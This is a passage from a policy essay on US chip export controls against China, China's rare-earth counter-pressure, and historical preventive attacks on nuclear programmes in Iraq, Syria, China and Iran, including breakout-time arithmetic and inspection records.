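Renting chips abroad was harder to stop, because the controls were written for goods that cross borders. A Chinese developer could train a model over the internet on thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing them. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

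In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule aimed at remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except where the user is American, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

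The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Reports of a 90-day delay confuse this deadline with the date the rule took effect.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 had a TPP of about 32 million, so the rule would cover a rented cluster well under half that size. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, but a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many separate operators, which would be awkward for training a large model but good enough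 for running one.

Chip export controls depend heavily on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that "the challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem" when he was asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips.

### Huang's testimony and the Chip Security Act

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators asked him about a past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

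Mollman and Feldman report that Huang acknowledged smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says that Nvidia did not sell restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, but Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it.

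Nvidia gains from looser controls and had long played down chip smuggling, so its chief executive Jensen Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens. It is weak evidence of how many chips get through. Huang also argued at the hearing that Nvidia should be free to sell older chips abroad, but that argument deserves more suspicion because it matches the company's interest.

The hearing gave new momentum to three bills that had been in Congress for months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect illegal diversion of exported AI chips, such as software that confirms a chip's location. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and, for at least 18 months, ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more of the machines used to make chips.

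None of the three was law by 9 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act in March, and the House's final version of the annual defence bill included all three. A senior Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Senate and the president would still have to approve it. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, but Nvidia and the White House had got a similar chip measure removed the year before.

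Even if the act passes, it may take effect slowly. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require the security measures. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, also points out that the act lists "periodic" inspections as one option but does not require surprise ones. A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to show them.

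### Have the controls held China back?

Supporters say the chip export controls have kept China short of computing power. Critics say the controls have pushed China to make its own chips sooner, and that the United States will eventually lose its influence as a result. Both could be right, because the shortage could come before the loss of influence.

The evidence for a shortage is strong. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from Huawei, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

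Estimates of Chinese AI chip production differ widely, but they too suggest that China lags behind. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The 910C's rated speed is about four-fifths that of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official who supports the controls, calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and only 2 per cent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and Nvidia can make far more of them.

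China also struggles to raise output because the controls cover chipmaking machines. It cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes with older ones, which is slower and ruins more chips. Huawei relied for a time on more than two million processor dies that TSMC had made for a front company. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the advanced kind of lithography machine. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one.

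Critics of the export controls point to Nvidia's lost sales in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. As quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026), he also says that blocking Nvidia surrenders the market to Chinese chips that can now do much of what Nvidia's do. The lost sales give Huawei revenue and a reason to improve, and give Chinese programmers a reason to write software for its chips. However, Huang's figure of zero counts only direct sales and leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

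It is hard to say how much of China's push for self-sufficiency in chips the controls caused. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial plan in 2015, long before the first controls. But the controls changed the behaviour of private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to help Huawei improve. In 2024 the government raised another 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for a third fund.

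The most telling evidence on this point is that Beijing restricted the H200 to protect demand for domestic chips, even though the H200 was better. If China's push for self-sufficiency were mainly a reaction to being cut off, the offer of better chips should have weakened it. Beijing's response suggests that lifting the controls in 2026 would have done little to stop the push, whatever role they played in starting it. It also suggests that Chinese leaders thought they could bear the shortage, or at least expected to come out of it with a stronger chip industry.

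The gap between American and Chinese models offers another test of the two views. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Suppose that a model's ability depended only on the computing power used to train it. If the leader's computing power grows *g* times a year and the follower's stays at 1/*r* of that, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log *r* / log *g* years. In a 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers, which covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent, so *r* is about 5. Epoch has estimated that training compute grows four to five times a year. With *g* at 4.5, the lag should be 1.07 years, or 13 months.

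The measured gap was about half that. Chinese developers seem to make up the difference with efficient methods, distillation from American models, published research and chips not included in counts of machines inside China. Cutting China's computing power therefore slows its progress less than one would expect. The measurement also covers only published models. A chip shortage may do more harm to things that model rankings do not capture, such as how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many copies of a model it can deploy.

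The case for keeping the controls depends partly on when AI is expected to become dangerous. If that happens before about 2030, a chip shortage in China now matters more than the factories China builds later. By the late 2030s, China may have a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict, so the controls might not help if the danger comes then. Measured against the earlier tests of delay, prevention and restraint, the controls have probably delayed China's progress but have plainly not prevented it.

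### China's counter-pressure

China can withhold goods too. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. It has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in some specialised chips. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, one day after BIS announced new chip controls.

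In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Car factories in several countries stopped work within weeks. After talks in June, China agreed to issue licences faster, and the United States lifted restrictions it had just placed on chip-design software. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the July decision to allow H20 sales to China again was part of the same deal.

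Both countries expanded their controls again that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, and claimed the right to require licences for some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump then threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side agreed to suspend its new controls for a year.

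China's pressure worked within months, whereas most sanctions fail even after years. Beijing made limited demands that Washington could meet with a signature, and Beijing could then resume shipments immediately. Its success also limits how hard the United States can press China over AI, since any new chip restriction may lead China to cut off magnets to American factories. China's Commerce Ministry again warned of countermeasures after the November 2026 rule on data centres, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

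The leverage a country gets from controlling rare earths erodes, as it does with chips. After China cut supplies to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japanese companies found other sources and reduced their dependence on China from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the main American rare-earth mine and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so for now China can still threaten to cut supplies.

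### Pressure without a demand

In the terms used earlier, the chip controls are denial rather than compellence. The United States has never said what China could do about AI to get them lifted. Three weeks before the first rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said of advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". China cannot satisfy that aim by changing its behavior. Even if it halted all frontier AI development and let inspectors in, the controls would not oblige the United States to sell it any chips.

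Nobody has offered China relief from the chip controls in exchange for restraint, so its failure to restrain its AI programme under them does not show that economic pressure over AI is useless. Without such an offer, the controls give Beijing no reason to accept a limit. They may give it a reason to refuse one, because a country already behind in chips could see a cap on AI development as a way to make its disadvantage permanent.

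Washington could use chip controls to compel China, rather than only to deny it chips, by promising sales once China met a condition such as a verified cap on training. The bargains of 2025 show that the United States is willing to trade on chip controls, though it received magnets and revenue rather than safer AI. China would also have to believe the promise, and Washington's recent record is poor. Sales of the H20 chip to China went from legal to banned and back within four months. The AI Overwatch Act might make this harder, since a president who needed Congress's approval to sell advanced chips could not promise them alone. Beijing could more easily trust a law that ended the controls on stated terms, but no such law is in prospect.

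The offer of chips may also appeal less to Beijing than American officials assume. Beijing restricted the H200 even when Washington offered it in return for 25 per cent of the sales revenue and no political concession. A promise of similar chips would therefore probably not persuade Beijing to limit frontier AI, which Chinese leaders value highly. Chipmaking machines could be a better offer because they would help China become self-sufficient, but that self-sufficiency would deprive the United States of the means to restore the pressure if China later broke its word.

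Any easing of the controls that the United States might offer will lose value as Huawei and SMIC improve, so the controls are most useful for bargaining while China is still short of chips. Even without a deal, they can give other countries more time to respond to a breakout, because with less computing power China would need longer to turn it into a lasting lead.

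## Preventive attacks on weapons programmes

When economic pressure looks too slow, a government may consider destroying the programme it fears. A preventive attack aims to stop a distant danger, while a pre-emptive attack responds to one that seems imminent. Both are forms of denial, though attackers usually hope the target will also give up. Almost all the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, and much of the debate is about one Israeli air raid in 1981.

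### The raid on Osirak

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from making nuclear weapons and required it to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian sites. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still described the purchase in public as a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

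Israel tried diplomacy and sabotage before its air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. France and the United States would not stop the project. In spring 1979 Israel bombed the reactor core in a French port but only damaged it, as Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Iranian jets attacked the site in September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, and hit only secondary buildings. The Israeli cabinet decided on its own raid that October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s flew more than 600 miles and destroyed the unfinished reactor in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

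The Osiraq reactor probably would not have given Iraq a bomb. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made each year. They range from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (the Israelis), with the Iraqis estimating 2 and the French 4. An advanced design needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for a first bomb would have taken between eight months and five years if nobody noticed. Reiter thinks somebody would have, because French technicians worked at the site every day and Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have needed extra fuel from France, which could have stopped supplying it.

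Israel had some reason to distrust these safeguards. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for several months after the Iranian raid, saying the site was unsafe. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

### What Iraq did next

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the attack on Osirak set off a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, but forced that programme to take a harder and slower technical route. Before June 1981, Iraq had no organisation, staff or money dedicated to acquiring nuclear weapons, Braut-Hegghammer wrote in an article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome*. By September it had a well-funded programme with a clear order from Saddam.

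Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the 400 were not yet working on a bomb in any organised way. Some accounts date the start of the weapons effort earlier. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, wrote that Saddam ordered a weapon in December 1979, but a former weapons inspector who had worked with him concluded that Hamza exaggerated.

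Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on the bomb and eventually run the programme. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the treaty, so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while secret work went on elsewhere. The scientists now tried to enrich uranium, raising the share of the type that can sustain an explosion. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge (a fast-spinning machine used for enrichment) and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

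Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett argues that losing the reactor left Iraq with enrichment problems it could not solve in time. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing a weapon by 1991, and that a bomb would have needed a design whatever fissile material it used.

The two sides disagree about whether an attack increases the work remaining in a weapons programme by a larger factor than it increases the programme's pace. If a programme needs *W* more years at its present pace, and an attack multiplies the remaining work by *a* and the pace by *b*, the new wait is *W* × *a*/*b*. The attack therefore delays the weapon only if *a* is larger than *b*. For example, if a programme is ten years from a bomb, and an attack doubles the remaining work but makes the government work three times as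 fast, the bomb arrives in under seven years.

For Iraq, *b* was probably large, because the earlier effort was so weak. Nobody can know whether Saddam, at war with Iran and hostile to Israel, would have started a serious programme later anyway. But in an August 1981 assessment, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021), US State Department officials judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily and might have increased its interest in the bomb.

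### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was a reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA agreed that it very probably was a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site and never rebuilt.

Syria had few nuclear experts and depended on a foreign supplier. Iraq had trained scientists, oil money and, later, centrifuge technology from West Germany. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state with little nuclear industry may decide that starting again is too expensive, while one that has already mastered most of the technology can rebuild faster and has officials and scientists who want to.

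Publicity may also have mattered. Israel announced the Osirak raid within a day but did not officially admit the Syrian one until 2018, which let President Assad avoid a public humiliation. The raid may have ended Syria's programme for good, but Syria had only about four years to revive it before civil war broke out in 2011 and the government lost control of the area around the site.

### When states attack, and what they gain

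In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that past violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and opposed foreign-policy interests each made this more likely. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back.

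In their next study, they examined whether each of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's programme. Peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), which summarises both studies, counts only two peacetime strikes, on Osirak and al-Kibar, so the peacetime finding depends heavily on how one judges Osirak. In both cases, the target had also concentrated its facilities in one place, a mistake that other governments have since learned to avoid.

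Attacks delayed a weapon most when the target was still far from having one. At that stage, international law also gives an attack the least support, and it is hardest to tell whether the target intends to build a weapon.

### Bombs and inspectors in Iraq

The 1991 Gulf War allows a comparison of bombing and inspection because both were used against Iraq's nuclear programme. American planners began the air campaign with two nuclear sites on their target list, but UN inspectors later found more than twenty. A former Iraqi nuclear official recalled in MEMRI's *Former Iraqi Nuclear Agency Official Dr. Alaa Al-Tamimi* (2024) that the secret programme escaped attack because the allies lacked intelligence about it, though bombs did damage some of its buildings.

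After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with sanctions to stay in place until it complied. Inspectors were allowed to go wherever they wanted. Iraq lied to them and moved equipment around, and in June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying away enrichment machinery. Even so, the IAEA had destroyed the main weapons facilities by the end of 1992. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

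Inspection succeeded after two rounds of bombing had failed, but Iraq had just lost a war and faced sanctions and further air strikes. Ordinary IAEA inspections in the 1980s, which covered only the sites Iraq declared, had missed the secret programme. This weakens Reiter's case a little, because inspectors might well have caught Iraq misusing Osirak but could not have stopped it from building something elsewhere.

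Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They based this partly on Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges but Iraq wanted for artillery rockets. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that renewed inspections had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. They found no nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

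### Why secrecy can lead to war

The invasion of Iraq was based on a factual mistake, but *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that a rational government can knowingly risk such a mistake. Its theory concerns large, rapid shifts in power. Some come from economic growth, which a country cannot easily halt to reassure its neighbours, and these can cause war even when everyone sees them coming. Debs and Monteiro consider shifts from growth rare and think most come from a decision to invest in weapons, which a threat of war can influence.

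A simplified version of their argument uses three quantities: the probability *q*, in the attacker's view, that the target is building the weapon; the attacker's loss *L* if the target succeeds; and the attacker's loss *c* from a war. If war reliably stops the programme, the attacker loses *c* by attacking and expects to lose *qL* by waiting, so attacking is better when *q* is greater than *c*/*L*.

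If everyone can see what the target is doing, *q* is either 0 or 1 and there is no war. When *L* is greater than *c*, the target does not start building, because it knows that doing so would bring an attack before the weapon was ready. If *c* is greater, the target builds the weapon and its rival accepts this.

Secrecy changes this, because the target may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this, so it cannot treat a lack of evidence as proof that there is no programme. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 20, attacking is better once *q* passes 20 per cent. A government could then go to war while believing there was a 79 per cent chance that the weapons programme did not exist. A government needs less evidence to start a war when it expects to lose less by fighting and expects the war to be more effective.

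Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the invasion of Iraq. American officials expected a short war, so their estimate of *c* was far too low. The theory also helps explain why good inspections can keep the peace as long as the stronger side believes their findings, which the US government did not in March 2003.

### China's bomb, 1963–64

None of these targets was a great power. The closest precedent for using force against one is a plan against China that the United States considered and dropped. China had begun work on a bomb in 1955, and by January 1963 President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. Declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) show that his administration did much more than talk about preventing it.

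In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff sent civilian officials a list of ways to pressure China into signing a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from propaganda to a blockade, air raids and the use of a small nuclear weapon. The chiefs warned that China might retaliate against an American attack, and that a government forced to sign a treaty might not keep it. They thought Soviet support could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

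Kennedy therefore sought Soviet help. In July his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, had instructions to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not discuss it. He said the bomb would make China "more restrained". He was also quarrelling with China over the leadership of world communism, and news of a plot with Washington would have damaged him badly.

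American officials then studied a commando raid by the Chinese Nationalists, who had ruled Taiwan since losing the civil war. Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. In December, after his assassination, the Joint Chiefs drew up a plan for conventional bombing, but it required a great many flights.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, supplied the main arguments against an attack. In 1963 he concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the known sites would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. The United States might not have found all the sites, and China would probably rebuild underground. China might also strike back at Taiwan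 or at American bases.

That last worry was well founded. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they believed that a plant at Baotou contained the reactor that would produce the plutonium. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they thought was behind schedule. Johnson had considered Baotou a feasible target for saboteurs. It had no plutonium reactor, though destroying the plant would have disrupted the supply of materials for enrichment.

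On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack. He was campaigning as the candidate of peace and was anxious to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. Johnson and his advisers left open the possibility of acting with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since a nuclear-armed China did not turn on its neighbours as Kennedy had feared. George Rathjens, an arms control official who reviewed the planner's work after the test, thought it had understated the danger.

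In Debs and Monteiro's terms, *q* was close to 1 because American leaders had little doubt that China was building a bomb. They held back because the likely harm from a war, *c*, seemed greater than the harm from a Chinese bomb, *L*. People who expect a rival's superintelligence to be catastrophic would put *L* much higher than officials did in 1964. But *c* has risen too, because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with then and now has hundreds.

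## Iran, where sanctions, sabotage, agreement and war were all tried

The raids on Iraq and Syria each tested one method on one reactor. Since 2006, foreign governments have tried to keep Iran from a nuclear weapon with sanctions, sabotage, a negotiated agreement and two bombing campaigns. For most of that time, IAEA inspectors counted Iran's equipment and weighed its uranium, so it is possible to compare all these methods by the same measures.

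Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and says its programme is peaceful. An exile group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons programme until 2003, and in March 2025 they still judged that it was not building a bomb. The dispute has mostly been about how fast Iran could build one if its leaders chose to.

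### Enrichment and breakout time

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the type that can fuel a nuclear explosion. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Nuclear power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent comes early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, and almost all the rest are uranium-238. A plant must remove 860 uranium-238 atoms to raise the share of uranium-235 to 5 per cent, another 105 to reach 20 per cent, about 23 more to reach 60 per cent, and only 4 more to reach 90 per cent. In separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, the step from 60 to 90 per cent is only about 1 per cent of the total.

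Breakout time here means the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms. It is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the work the centrifuges do in a year. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb takes about 5,000 units of work, and each of Iran's oldest centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year. With the 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 agreement allowed, breakout takes 5,000 / (5,060 × 0.9), or about 1.1 years. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens this considerably. Building a weapon from the uranium would take months more, perhaps over a year.

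The table shows the programme in each phase. The uranium column gives the weight of uranium held as gas, the form centrifuges use. Breakout times are rough estimates.

| | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium and highest level | Breakout time | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006, first UN sanctions | About 330 | Almost none, under 5% | Over 10 years | Declared sites |
| November 2009, during Stuxnet | About 8,700 | 1,190 kg, under 5% | Several months | Declared sites |
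| November 2010, after Stuxnet | About 8,400 | 2,150 kg, 20% | Several months | Declared sites |
| November 2013, height of sanctions | About 19,000 | 5,000 kg, 20% | 2–3 months | Declared sites |
| 2016–18, agreement in force | About 6,100, of which 5,060 enriching | At most 203 kg, 3.67% | About 1 year | Daily visits, cameras, workshops and mines |
| Early June 2025, seven years after US withdrawal | Nearly 22,000 | 9,040 kg, 60% | About a week | Declared sites, but not centrifuge workshops |
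| September 2025, after the strikes, as UN sanctions returned | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody can calculate it | Undamaged sites only |
| November 2026, nine months into the second war | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody can calculate it | Bushehr power station only |

### Sanctions and Stuxnet

The UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006 and imposed its first sanctions that December. Over the next seven years Iran went from about 330 centrifuges to 19,000.

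Until 2012 the sanctions mainly blocked nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of people and companies involved. Then the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. Barry Blechman, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had warned that sanctions on dealings with the central bank would break up the coalition against Iran's programme and have almost no effect on the people who made nuclear decisions. The coalition held, and in June 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. That November Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent in return for limited relief.

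Sabotage had started earlier. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, got into the controllers at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly one in nine, in late 2009 and early 2010. Yet its stock of low-enriched uranium grew by four-fifths in the year to November 2010. The New York Times later reported an Obama administration estimate that the operation had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' figures, although Iran might have expanded even faster without the worm. Security researchers identified Stuxnet in June 2010, which gave Iran the chance to clean its computers.

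### The 2015 agreement

Iran reached the agreement, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. Before it took effect in January 2016, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It also poured concrete into the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium. In return, the other parties lifted the UN's nuclear sanctions, the EU's oil embargo and the American penalties on foreign buyers and banks. The limit on working centrifuges was to last ten years, and the limits on the uranium stockpile and enrichment level were to last fifteen.

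The negotiators also needed a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, since Russia or China could veto new ones. Under the "snapback" mechanism, any party to the agreement could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop them from returning.

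Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Twice in 2016 it slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors need, and corrected this both times. The agreement dealt less well with Iran's earlier secret work. The IAEA's inquiry into that work paused from 2015 to 2018, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), and a new one began in 2019.

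President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and did not cover missiles. He restored American sanctions, which cut Iran's oil exports by about four-fifths, more than the earlier sanctions had. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in steps. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

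Iran also cut back inspections. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond declared sites, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never reconstruct its record of how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. When the IAEA's board criticised Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024), published the same month, found that Iran's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium was already growing.

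### Bombing and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. On 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. By the time the fighting stopped on 24 June, the attacks had damaged an unfinished reactor and seven facilities that held nuclear material.

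The strikes did far more damage than Stuxnet had. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the plants they hit (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). The institute could not rule out a route at any undiscovered plants.

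Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, shortly before the clause was due to expire, and the UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Legally, the clause worked as designed, since Russia and China could not stop it, although both joined Iran in rejecting the result. Snapback did not give inspectors more access. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. On 20 November, the IAEA's board demanded full information about Iran's uranium, which the British ambassador called "no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

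Inspectors returned to 12 of the 13 facilities that the strikes had not damaged, and the thirteenth was a construction site with no nuclear material. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, also records that the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February, with technical discussions due the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

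This second campaign seems to have done much less damage to the nuclear programme than the first. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. The images also showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, did not count any of the 2026 attacks as a major strike on a nuclear site. But the attacks halted all inspections until June, and since then inspectors have been able to visit only Bushehr.

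### What is known in late 2026

The last reliable figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium is 440.9 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent, as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms each. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance before the second war, but inspectors have been unable to check whether Iran moved anything. The IAEA aims to verify such material every month, but by November 2026 it had gone 17 months without doing so.

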